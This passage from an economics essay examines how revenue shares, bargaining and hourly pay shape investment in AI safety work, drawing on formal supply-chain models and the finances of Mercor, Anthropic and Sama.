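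This rule leaves little funding for an input that hardly affects sales. Suppose that doubling the spending on careful grading of refusals would raise revenue by only 0.7%, which corresponds to *a* = 0.01. The developer would offer the vendor 1% of revenue, and the vendor would spend only 1% of that on careful grading. For every $100 of revenue, the vendor would therefore spend one cent, whereas a single owner interested only in profit would spend a dollar. The low responsiveness reduces both the share the developer offers and the fraction of it that the vendor spends.

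Even the dollar might be far too little, because the formula counts only revenue. If a model helps someone poison a stranger, the stranger's loss doesn't reduce *R* unless the scandal drives customers away. Neither company could have much reason to pay for this input, even if society depended heavily on it. Correcting the split would raise spending from a cent to at most a dollar. The rest of the gap would come from harm to outsiders, which is a separate problem from the split. Safety work also may not have a low *a*. A hospital may refuse to buy a model that gives dangerous advice, and careful grading would then affect sales a great deal.

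The rule also assumes that neither side pays the other upfront. In the first example, joint profit is $37.5 million at an equal split, compared with $32.5 million at the developer's preferred 25%. The vendor could pay the developer about $10.6 million upfront for a half share. The vendor would still make $8.1 million, and the developer's profit would rise to about $29.4 million. Franchisees make this kind of payment. A vendor with plenty of cash might too, but a data worker is unlikely to.

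### Blockbuster's tapes

The best-known success of revenue sharing comes from video rental. *Supply Chain Coordination with Revenue-Sharing Contracts* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2005) describes how a shop used to pay about $65 for a tape and collect about $3 per rental, so it needed 22 rentals to cover the price. A new film is popular for only a few weeks, so shops bought too few copies. In 1998 Blockbuster, a large American chain, agreed to give its suppliers a share of its rental income, probably 30 to 45%, and the price of a tape fell to $8. If Blockbuster kept half the income, a tape would pay for itself after about six rentals.

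Blockbuster's share of the rental market rose from 24% in 1997 to 40% in 2002. That rise may have had causes other than revenue sharing, but *Vertical contracts in the video rental industry* (2008) fitted an economic model to weekly data from 1998 to mid-2000 and estimated that revenue sharing raised upstream and downstream firms' profits on popular titles by 10% each and also benefited customers.

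The shop kept only part of the revenue and still made better decisions, which looks like a counterexample to Holmstrom's theorem. The arrangement worked because the companies divided the cost of the tapes as well as the revenue. Suppose a tape costs the studio $10 to supply and the shop keeps 60% of the revenue. If the studio charges $6, the shop buys another tape whenever 60% of the extra revenue exceeds $6, which means the extra revenue exceeds $10. A single owner of both companies would follow the same rule. Cachon and Lariviere prove more generally that if the wholesale price is set this way, the shop's profit is a constant fraction of the total, so the choice that maximizes total profit also maximizes the shop's. This holds for any percentage the two companies agree on.

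The arrangement depends on being able to count tapes. Cachon and Lariviere also consider advertising, service and other efforts that raise sales but that a contract cannot specify. The shop bears the whole cost of these efforts, so a shop that keeps 60% of revenue stops spending on them once another dollar would bring in less than $1.67 of revenue. The supplier could offer to cover part of the cost, but the shop would then have an incentive to exaggerate it. A contract that leads the shop to stock the right number of tapes therefore also reduces the effort it puts into selling them.

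A supplier may choose such a contract anyway. In a simple version of their model, the supplier leaves all the revenue with the shop if the shop's effort has a strong enough effect on demand. If the effect is weaker, the supplier does best by pushing the shop's share towards zero, even though this lowers total profit. The formula differs from the one for the vendor and developer, but it similarly implies that a company with the power to set terms protects a partner's incentives only as far as its own income depends on them.

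Cachon and Lariviere think revenue sharing suited video rental because the shops' effort hardly mattered. Customers picked a box off the shelf without much help from the staff, and the shops' computers already tracked every rental. Elsewhere, checking a partner's revenue can cost more than revenue sharing would add in profit. In one of their examples, with a single retailer, an ordinary wholesale price achieves 75% of the best possible profit. With five retailers in moderate competition, it achieves more than 90%.

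Revenue sharing suits data labelling poorly for two reasons. Labellers' attention matters a great deal, but it cannot be counted the way physical goods can. A vendor paid a percentage would also need to audit the developer's sales, and a developer with twenty vendors would be audited by all of them.

Where effort does matter, Cachon and Lariviere propose charging the shop a percentage of the revenue it *should* earn with efficient effort, and letting it keep whatever it actually earns. This divides the profit without reducing the shop's reward for extra work. But if the supplier's hidden effort matters as well, a payment based on expected revenue gives the supplier no reason to make that effort.

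### Hourly pay

Most of this has little to do with an individual data worker's situation. Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour to train AI models, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). A flat hourly rate removes the revenue incentive, so *s*ᵢ′ in the condition for a member of Holmstrom's team is zero whether the rate is $10 or $1,000.

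Giving these workers a revenue share instead would hardly help. If 30,000 people divided 30% of a product's revenue equally, each would receive a thousandth of a cent of every additional dollar, which is too little to make anyone reread a borderline answer. A more generous split would not change this much, because the incentive is weak mostly due to the number of people sharing the revenue.

Paying per label would give labellers a much stronger incentive, but it would reward the number of labels rather than their quality. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a job in which only some parts are easy to measure. Rewarding those parts draws the worker's attention away from the rest. When an important part is hard enough to measure, a fixed wage can be the best contract, even if the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences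 cites a field experiment in Chinese factories in which a piece-rate bonus raised output but lowered quality. Workers paid per label lose money when they pause over a hard case, a problem that hourly pay avoids.

So hourly pay for grading refusals may be sensible, and its prevalence isn't evidence that developers undervalue the work. But with hourly pay, something else has to keep people careful. Professional pride may do so, and the hope of better-paid work may too if future employers can see how good the work was.

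The remaining option is monitoring, backed by the threat of losing future business, as with the Japanese carmakers' suppliers. Franchise chains also rely on it, but Lafontaine and Raynaud point out that the threat works only if the franchisee is earning more than it could elsewhere. Suppose an hourly job pays $10 an hour more than the worker's next best option and should last another 100 hours. Losing it would cost the worker $1,000. If a spot check would catch careless work one time in ten, the expected cost of carelessness is $100. Doubling either the wage premium or the chance of detection would raise that to $200. The hourly rate can therefore affect effort, but only if somebody can recognise bad work.

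Holmstrom and Milgrom add that employers can restrict what else people do with their time, and they expect more of this where performance is hard to measure. Lawsuits against Mercor allege something similar. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*, the plaintiffs say the company monitors contractors' computers and shares the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. A screenshot can show that a worker had the refusal guidelines open, but not whether the worker thought about them.

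## What formal models of the AI supply chain show about safety investment

Most formal models of the AI supply chain start after data labelling, with a developer that supplies a general-purpose model to companies that build products on it. Much like the annotation vendor in the earlier examples, this upstream developer pays for safety work but gets only part of its value. Whether this makes the final product less safe depends largely on whether the downstream companies can do the missing work themselves.

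### Splitting the revenue before anyone invests

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2024) models a deal between a developer and a specialist, a company that adapts the developer's model to one field, such as law or medicine. They first agree on the fraction *δ* of revenue that the developer will receive. The developer then invests to raise the model's performance to *α*₀. The specialist sees the result and decides whether to pay for further improvement, up to *α*₁. The product earns revenue *r*(*α*₁), which the companies split as agreed. In the paper's example, the developer gets 80% of revenue and brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If the product then earns 25, the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5.

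With *C*₀ and *C*₁ for the two companies' costs, the payoffs are

Developer: *δr*(*α*₁) − *C*₀(*α*₀)

Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*r*(*α*₁) − *C*₁(*α*₁; *α*₀)

Here *δ* is a revenue share, not a bargaining share. The companies bargain over it before spending anything, and neither can reopen the deal later. So this game has no hold-up, only the weaker incentives that come with a fixed share.

The paper's main example has revenue equal to performance, and costs that rise with the square of each company's improvement: *c*₀*α*₀² for the developer and *c*₁(*α*₁ − *α*₀)² for the specialist. The specialist moves last and adds (1 − *δ*)/2*c*₁, whatever the developer has done. The developer expects this and adds *δ*/2*c*₀. Final performance is the sum:

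*α*₁ = *δ*/2*c*₀ + (1 − *δ*)/2*c*₁

If both companies are equally good at improving the model, *c*₀ equals *c*₁ and *δ* drops out, because cutting the developer's share reduces its contribution by as much as it increases the specialist's. The table shows this with invented costs (*c*₀ = *c*₁ = 0.01, in millions of dollars), chosen so that a single owner of both companies would spend $25 million on each kind of work and earn $100 million. A single owner would have the same figures in the earlier example of a vendor and a developer, where revenue depended on the two companies' spending multiplied together. The last column repeats the revenue from that example.

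| Upstream share | Developer spends | Specialist spends | Revenue if contributions add | Revenue if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25 | 6.25 | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 14.1 | 50 | 43.3 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 20.3 | 50 | 30 |

When the two companies' contributions add together, a lopsided split leaves the customer with the same product but still wastes money, because one company does expensive extra work that the other could have done cheaply. Joint profit falls from $37.5 million at an equal split to $29.5 million when one company gets 10%.

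This result depends on the two companies having equal costs. If the developer's improvements cost half as much as the specialist's, cutting the developer's share from 50% to 10% reduces final performance from 75 to 55. So a small upstream share can reduce performance even when contributions simply add up, if the upstream company can improve the product more cheaply. The share that maximises joint profit is *c*₁/(*c*₀ + *c*₁), which is Lafontaine and Raynaud's franchise formula in different notation.

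In the multiplied example, a company powerful enough to dictate the split did best by giving away a quarter of revenue. In this example, a developer with that power keeps all the revenue unless the specialist can improve the model at lower cost. If the specialist's costs are half the developer's, the developer keeps two thirds.

Some specialists pay for no improvement at all. Laufer and colleagues sort them into contributors, who improve the model before selling it, free-riders, who sell it as it is, and abstainers, who stay out. For many kinds of cost and revenue, two facts about the unimproved model go a long way towards deciding which of these a specialist will be. Suppose a specialist keeps 20% of revenue, and the unimproved model would earn $10 million in its field. If launching the product costs $1 million, the specialist's $2 million share covers it and the specialist takes the deal.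 It also improves the model if the next dollar of work would add $6 to revenue, since it keeps $1.20 of that, but not if the dollar would add only $4. If the launch costs $3 million and improvement doesn't pay, the specialist abstains. (If the launch costs $3 million and improvement does pay, these facts don't settle the matter, because enough improvement might or might not cover the shortfall.)

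Free-riders matter for safety because their customers depend entirely on the developer's work.

### A safety rule that lowers safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) give the AI model two qualities that customers pay for, performance and safety. They also add a regulator who can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The specialist can increase the model's safety but cannot reduce it. This is a generous assumption, and a footnote in the paper mentions evidence that fine-tuning a model for performance can degrade its safety.

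The worked example uses an equal revenue split and the same costs and revenues as the table above, in different units. With no rules, the developer and the specialist each contribute 25 units of safety, for a total of 50. A rule requiring the specialist's finished product to reach 40 lowers safety to 40, even though the product exceeded that level without the rule.

The rule backfires because it lets the developer predict what the specialist will do and exploit it. Without the rule, the developer earns half of $50 million from safety and spends $6.25 million, for a profit of $18.75 million. With it, the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to reach the minimum of 40 alone. The developer then earns half of $40 million at no cost, for a profit of $20 million. Any minimum between 37.5 and 50 backfires for the same reason.

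| Minimum safety | Developer's contribution | Total safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Specialist must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Developer must reach 50, specialist 100 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

The last row shows the combination of rules that gives the two companies the highest joint profit in Laufer and colleagues' simulations. Each company does twice as much safety work as before, and each is better off. Under a voluntary agreement, the specialist would have broken its promise when its turn came, because it keeps only half of what its last dollar of work brings in. The developer knows this, so it wouldn't have kept its side either. A legal minimum for both companies makes the promise credible and raises their safety work to the levels a single owner would have chosen. This solves Holmstrom's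 team problem by restricting effort directly, without changing the revenue shares.

The paper proves that backfiring can occur with any split that gives both companies something, not just an equal one, as long as costs are quadratic and the market already leads both companies to invest in both qualities. Backfiring also occurred in simulations of nearly 50,000 combinations of rules and revenue shares, when the companies could choose the share that suited them jointly once they knew the rules. These results show that harmful rules exist, but they don't estimate how often real regulators would choose one.

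Total safety depends on the developer's upstream share through the same formula as performance. Cutting that share makes the product less safe if the developer's safety work costs less than the specialist's, and safer if it costs more. If the costs are equal, total safety does not change.

### Bargaining after the money is spent

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, replaces the fixed revenue share with a negotiated fee. One developer sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice when somebody asks about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents through fines or lost reputation, and the developer bears none of it directly. The moves come in this order:

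1. The developer chooses *n*, the amount of general safety data on which it will train the model.
2. Each firm negotiates an access fee with the developer, whose bargaining power is *φ*, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Each firm chooses *k*, the amount of additional safety data it will collect for its own use of the model.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

The developer has already spent its money when negotiations over fees begin, so *φ* is a bargaining share. The developer is in the same position as the printing-press owner whose machine is already installed.

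What protects a firm against accidents is its effective amount of safety data,

*k* + *n*^*ρ*

where *ρ*, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general data transfers to the firm's own task. If *ρ* is one half, 10,000 general examples do the work of 100 tailored ones. (Strictly, *n* includes one unit for the model's safety before any additional training.) The avoidable part of a firm's accident costs is proportional to

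*b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *b* measures how expensive unsafe behaviour is and *β* how quickly data reduces it. This form comes from scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's errors decline as its training data grows. Each further example helps, but by less than the one before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten agencies, a tailored example costs $20, a general one costs $1 and *ρ* is one half. Each agency wants 200 effective examples in total, because beyond that another one would save it less than $20 in accident costs. Every effective example that the developer supplies saves each agency $20, so the agencies and the developer together gain from more general data until *n* reaches 10,000, where one more general example saves the ten agencies a total of $1, equal to its cost.

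The developer stops much sooner. Each agency's fee gives it only a fraction *φ* of what the agency gains from using the model. If *φ* is one half, the developer gets 50 cents for the example that saves the agencies a dollar, so that example isn't worth collecting. It stops at 2,500, a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. In general, the developer's investment as a fraction of that amount is

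*φ*^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

The developer underinvests in safety because it is paid for only part of the surplus its safety work creates. The agencies would together pay more for better training, but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has chosen how much to invest.

This formula applies when the firms pay a flat subscription and do some safety work of their own. If they pay per token instead, the developer invests even less. Per-token fees raise a firm's cost of serving each customer, so a fee that costs the firm a dollar of profit brings the developer less than a dollar. With ten firms whose services are moderately close substitutes (Tsoy's measure of substitutability set at one half), the developer would invest about a sixth of the amount that is best for the industry, compared with a quarter under a flat subscription.

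### Why the chatbots are just as safe

So far, the model supports the claim that upstream parties do too little when they get only part of the return. But the agencies make up for this by collecting more examples of their own. If the developer collected 10,000 general examples, each agency would get the equivalent of 100 tailored ones and add 100 of its own. If the developer collects only 2,500, each agency gets the equivalent of 50 and adds 150, for the same total of 200.

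Tsoy proves this for the model as a whole. When firms do any safety work of their own, they continue until one more example would save them less than it costs, and neither amount depends on *φ*. The developer's weak bargaining position therefore changes who does the safety work and what it costs, but not how much safety the customer gets. In the example, the developer saves $7,500, but the ten agencies spend $10,000 more because each collects its own examples of customers asking for legal advice, which the developer could have collected once for all of them. The net loss is $2,500.

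The agencies may even aim for more safety than would maximise their combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can gain partly by taking business from its rivals. If *β* is 1, ten agencies that are moderately close substitutes each aim for twice the effective safety data that would maximise combined profit.

The result fails when the developer supplies so much safety data that the firms add none. This can happen when there are many firms, because one general dataset then serves all of them. In this case, safety increases with *φ*, the developer's bargaining power. With *ρ* at one half and *β* at 1, total safety data is proportional to the cube root of *φ*, so halving *φ* reduces the total by about 21%, unless the firms start adding data before it falls that far.

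Tsoy's model also supports the distinction between a party's total pay and what it gets for additional work. In an extension with several developers, competition lowers the fees but doesn't change safety investment, because a rival's offer reduces the developer's total income without changing what it receives for one more example.

### Why weak rules do not backfire here

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level for the firms' finished products never reduces anyone's investment, and has no effect if it is set below the level the firms would choose anyway. In the example, a rule requiring 150 effective examples changes nothing, and a rule requiring 250 leads each agency to collect 200 of its own instead of 150. Tsoy attributes the disagreement with the backfiring paper to its stylised quadratic costs and the lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining.

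The two games probably give different results because the bargaining differs. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer gets a fixed percentage of revenue and pays nothing towards the specialist's costs. Once a rule guarantees the specialist's final level of safety, the developer's own safety work no longer raises revenue, so the developer has no incentive to do it. In Tsoy's game, the developer and the agency divide what is left after the agency's costs. An agency that receives a less safe model has to spend more on its own safety data, so it gains less from the model and agrees to a lower fee. With *φ* at one half, every additional $20 that the agency must spend reduces its fee by $10, with or without a rule. The developer therefore never gets a free ride on the agency's safety work.

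The upstream party can thus pass its work on to others when its contract fixes a percentage of sales, but it pays for some of the consequences when its fee is negotiated afterwards. This is an unexpected advantage of negotiating afterwards, which also causes hold-up. But the agency has to know how safe the model is when it negotiates, and a buyer of data labels often can't tell how careful the labellers were.

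### When one party's work replaces another's

Tsoy's reassuring result comes from adding the two kinds of data together, in the sum *k* + *n*^*ρ*. The total has diminishing returns, so the two kinds are substitutes. When one is scarce, the other becomes more valuable, so somebody supplies it.

Suppose instead that a firm's tailored data worked only on top of an equal amount of effective training by the developer. If the developer's contribution fell from 100 to 50, the agencies couldn't make up the difference. They would have no reason to collect more than 50 examples of their own, and effective safety would also be limited to 50. The argument about underfunded upstream work depends on the other parties either being unable to replace the missing work at a reasonable cost or being discouraged by its absence.

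Adding two contributions together does not by itself make them substitutes. What matters is whether further improvements become less valuable or more valuable as the total grows. Two models that have nothing to do with safety show the other possibilities. In Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, the quality of a product is the developer's base quality plus the amount of data that a downstream firm uses for fine-tuning. A better product sells more units at a higher margin, so the return on quality grows with quality. At given prices, a firm therefore uses more data when it starts from a better base model. (It uses less when price competition intensifies, because it then earns less from each improvement.)

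In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a developer that opens up its technology makes fine-tuning cheaper for the company that deploys it, and that company then does more fine-tuning. The model doesn't add the two companies' contributions together.

| Model | How upstream work affects the value or cost of downstream work | Downstream response to more upstream work |
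|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Makes it less valuable | Does less |
| Laufer and colleagues, without rules | No effect | Does the same |
| Qian and colleagues | Makes it more valuable | Does more |
| Xu and colleagues | Makes it cheaper | Does more |

The rows are assumptions, chosen partly because they make the mathematics manageable, and none of the papers derives its row from data on safety work. These assumptions largely determine the answer to the question about upstream shares.

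Different kinds of safety work probably belong in different rows. A travel agency can collect examples of its customers asking for legal advice and train its chatbot to decline. It could hardly repeat a developer's work on requests for help with a biological weapon, because it lacks the experts and the test material. It would also have little reason to try, since most of the victims would not be its customers.

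Tsoy's paper explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only lower-impact errors of the kind that scaling laws describe. The firms in the model top up safety because accidents cost them money. If an accident costs them nothing, the target of 200 examples shrinks or disappears, and the developer's incentive shrinks too, because its reward comes only from the firms' savings. The paper's standard measure of market welfare also omits direct harm to consumers, although an appendix adds it. So the finding that total safety doesn't depend on *φ* is reassuring about errors such as bad legal advice, but it doesn't apply to a model that helps someone poison a city's water.

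The analysis also assumes that all firms are alike, that regulators enforce rules perfectly, and that access to the AI model never lets one firm drive the others out of business, but these assumptions are less worrying for this question. Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, access fees rise and safety investment stays the same.

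### The missing data worker

The safety models leave out the data suppliers, such as Scale AI and Mercor, that Cen and colleagues place upstream of the developers. In these models, the upstream party is a developer such as OpenAI or Google, and its bargaining power or revenue share concerns what it gets from application companies. A finding that the developer gets too little of the surplus therefore doesn't show that labellers do too. A larger share for the developer might not change what labellers receive.

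Tsoy's model represents data workers only as a price. The paper lists human labelling and red-teaming among the ways of producing safety data, and assumes that the developer can buy any number of examples at the same quality and cost per example. Under this assumption, cheaper labelling leads to more safety data. In the example, halving the cost of a general example from $1 to 50 cents would lead the developer to collect 10,000 instead of 2,500. Taken literally, the model implies that developers should pay labellers as little as possible, because it leaves out the possibility that poor pay makes them less careful.

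Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) criticize this neglect more generally in *The Economics of AI Training Data*. They describe data as the least understood input to AI production and want economists to include it explicitly in production functions, the formulas that relate inputs to output. They also compiled training-data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that most paid nothing to the material's original creators.

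Some models focus on data workers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) both study a company that pays an annotator but cannot dictate how carefully they work. The annotator's payoff is the benefit of the payment minus the effort that good work requires, and the company's payoff is the value of the data minus the payment. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, each improvement in quality, such as from 95% to 96%, takes more effort than the last and is worth less to the company. The company has to design a payment that makes careful work worthwhile. One way it can check the work is to include golden questions, to which it already knows the answers.

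These models include what the supply-chain models lack, but they do not extend beyond the developer. They treat the value of good data as a given function of its quality. No application company pays for the resulting model, and revenue shares do not affect how much the developer is willing to spend on care. No published model seems to include a labeller, a developer and an application company in the same chain.

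We can use Tsoy's numbers to sketch roughly what such a model would add. Suppose the developer pays labellers a flat rate, and they take so little care that each label is worth half as much as a careful one. The developer would then buy 1,250 labels instead of 2,500, because each dollar buys less safety. Care and quantity are complements here, so the developer ends up with the equivalent of 625 careful labels, a quarter of the original amount rather than the half that carelessness alone would leave. Each agency then receives the equivalent of 25 tailored examples from the developer instead of 50. But each agency can still fill the gap, so it collects 175 of its own, which brings its total back to 200.

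So complementarity among the upstream inputs makes the final product less safe only if companies further down the chain can't or won't supply the missing care.

Adding another tier would also weaken the reward for careful labelling. Suppose the developer gets half of what the agencies gain from better labels, and a vendor could negotiate for half of the developer's gain. The vendor would then receive a quarter of the agencies' gain, because the shares multiply along the chain. Each additional indispensable person on Hart and Moore's yacht reduced the chef's reward in a similar way. A data worker on a flat hourly rate would still get none of the gain.

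### The missing red-teamer

Red-teaming doesn't fit the sum *k* + *n*^*ρ* very well. A successful attack shows the developer where the model fails, but the developer still has to produce training examples or a filter to repair the fault. The attack report is worth little without that repair, which may never happen if nobody reports the fault. Red-teaming and repair therefore look like complements, at least until an application company finds the same weakness itself. A formal model with a testing tier might support the worry about underfunding more than the existing ones do.

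Sharing revenue with red-teamers would give them a reason to look less hard for serious flaws, since finding one may delay the release. Better labelling, by contrast, usually makes a model easier to sell. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate, warns against red-teamers holding equity in the developer or gaining substantially from deployment. In the paper's hypothetical arrangement, contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they uncover, while outside participants in a bug bounty earn money only for getting the model to fulfil forbidden requests.

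Paying testers only for the problems they find can discourage them from improving their methods. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model a market in which governments set safety targets and AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. If regulators are rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave more safely when regulators watch more closely. A regulator that invests in better detection then finds less to catch and loses income. The paper argues for rewarding vigilance itself, which requires somebody to judge how vigilant a tester has been when it reports no problems.

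## How money reaches annotation vendors and data workers

Revenue shares in the AI industry mostly go to companies that sell models to customers. Annotation vendors seem to charge by the hour, the task or the project, and data workers get an hourly rate or a fee per task. No published contract or filing appears to give a vendor or a data worker a share of a model's revenue.

### Who gets a percentage

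When a bank buys access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon collects the payment and keeps part of it. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* relays figures from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Reuters obtained in September 2026. About $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon and Google in this way, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters estimated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for this, or 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue at 48% for the first half of 2026. The 16 cents is an average, so individual contracts may set other rates.

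Cloud companies are well placed for such a deal because they don't have to take Anthropic's word for how much it sold. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it. An annotation vendor owed a percentage of sales would have to pay for an audit to check the sales figure.

The vendor would also have to agree with Anthropic on what counts as revenue. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the bank's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's part as a sales and marketing cost. According to 龙, OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules call for it, because Anthropic is the main party to the sale. On a $100 sale, a vendor with a 10% share would get $10 under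 Anthropic's definition, but $8.40 if revenue excluded the cloud company's 16%.

OpenAI has its own revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft, an early investor. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until an expert panel confirmed that it had built artificial general intelligence. The announcement did not include the percentage.

A supplier that owns shares in a model's developer can also profit from the model's success, so it has some reason to care how well the final product sells even if its contract pays a flat price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock that belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, but no annotation vendor is known to be one.

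### Guaranteed orders for computing power

Amazon and Google are also upstream of Anthropic, because they supply the computing power it uses to train and run its models. Anthropic doesn't pay for this with a fixed percentage of its sales, so the cost can rise or fall relative to revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later they cost 55% of its revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion. The ratio fell because Anthropic had committed to much of its capacity in advance, and revenue then grew faster than the bills.

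Anthropic must pay some of these bills even if it doesn't use the computers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counts at least $269 billion in commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. EconoTimes puts the commitment for Amazon's cloud alone at a minimum of $110 billion through April 2036. These contracts resemble those in Edlin and Reichelstein's theory, in which a guaranteed order protects a supplier's investment. Amazon can build a data centre with some confidence that Anthropic will have to pay for it.

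Data workers rarely have such a guarantee. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay about television workers who now train AI, describes a project planned for 20 hours a week over two months, or about 160 hours. The writer worked ten hours a week for two weeks, with constant interruptions, before the project ended one morning without notice.

The table puts these payments next to those on the path from a law firm to a lawyer.

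| Who pays whom | For what | How the price works |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm pays Harvey | Legal software | Subscription |
| Harvey pays model developers | Use of their models | Apparently by amount of use |
| Anthropic pays Amazon and Google | Sales through their clouds | About 16% of each sale |
| Anthropic pays Amazon and Google | Computing power | Capacity committed in advance |
| Model developer pays annotation vendor | Labels, grades, test tasks | By the hour, task or project |
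| Annotation vendor pays data worker | The same | Hourly rate or fee per task |

### Mercor's finances

Mercor has the most detailed public figures of any annotation vendor. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from model developers.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子's account of the same report. At a 33% margin, direct costs take 67% of revenue. Contractors receive about two thirds of revenue, so their pay seems to make up nearly all of the direct costs.

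Mercor started with a similar split. According to Contrary Research, its first client paid $500 a week for a software developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30%, leaving the developer about $350. Mercor has since moved from recruiting programmers to training AI models, but the workers' share has changed little.

Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If it continues to count contractors' pay as a direct cost, contractors could receive at most 54% of revenue in 2027 and 44% in 2030.

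These percentages could fall without anyone taking a pay cut. Consider a contractor who now gets $100 of a customer's $150. Mercor could reach 44% by cutting the contractor's pay to $66, or by leaving the pay alone and charging the customer about $227. It could also sell more products that need few contractors. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a company that builds imitation office software in which AI agents can practise. If a third of Mercor's revenue came from products with no contractors at all, contractors could keep their two thirds of everything else and still end up with 44% of the total. (Such products have costs of their own, so they would have to bring in somewhat more than a third.)

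The forecast also assumes that Mercor's customer base will change, with less than a third of revenue coming from model developers by 2030, so the 56% would mostly reflect work for other companies. Mercor prepared these figures for potential investors, which gave it an incentive to show rising margins.

A smaller percentage could still mean more money in total. In June 2026 Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, two thirds of which is about $1.3 billion. Mercor expected a rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, 54% of which would be about $1.5 billion. So the fall in the labour share of vendor revenue would not by itself show that data workers were worse off.

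If margins rise, Mercor's owners will benefit. Foody announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, in a deal that also let employees sell shares. Most of Mercor's data workers are contractors rather than employees, so they presumably had no shares to sell.

### Human data as a fraction of a developer's revenue

No model developer seems to publish its total spending on human data. Even much bigger costs are hard to find. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, points out that Anthropic's two largest computing deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals.

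For a sense of scale, Mercor took roughly $560 million from all model developers in the first half of 2026, equal to 3.4% of Anthropic's revenue over the same months. Contractors received two thirds of that, or 2.3% of Anthropic's revenue. Even if the whole $560 million had come from Anthropic, the company would have spent about sixteen times as much on compute and infrastructure.

This suggests that data workers as a group receive a few per cent of model revenue. It doesn't set an upper limit on Anthropic's spending on human data, because developers can also buy from Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, or hire people directly.

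Whether a few per cent of revenue is too little depends on how strongly revenue responds to labelling, as in the earlier formula with two inputs. If spending 10% more on labelling raised revenue by 0.3%, a single owner of the whole chain would spend 3% of revenue on it. If it raised revenue by 2%, the owner would spend 20%, and the industry would be spending far too little. No public estimate of this response seems to exist, so spending figures can't show whether developers underfund labelling, even judged by their own profits.

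### Sama's contract with OpenAI

The best-known example of low pay for AI work involved safety. In 2021 and 2022, workers at Sama, a company with an office in Kenya, read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for toxic text. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* also reports pay of less than $2 an hour for data workers at companies like Sama.

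By TIME's figures, Sama's workers took home between 11% and 16% of the contract rate, compared with about two thirds at Mercor. These shares are not quite comparable, because the Sama figures are after tax and Mercor's contractors presumably still owe tax on their two thirds. Sama told TIME that the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of team leaders and quality analysts. It put take-home pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, or at most 30% of what OpenAI paid.

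OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for paying the workers. This is a problem for proposals to improve labelling by making developers pay vendors more. If OpenAI had doubled the rate it paid Sama to $25 an hour, the workers reading the passages would have earned more only if Sama had passed some of the increase on to them.

Some vendors get workers through staffing firms. GlobalLogic, which supplies people to rate the output of Google's AI, employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven such firms. Each staffing firm presumably keeps part of Google's payment, but the amounts are not public.

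### From under $2 to $1,000 an hour

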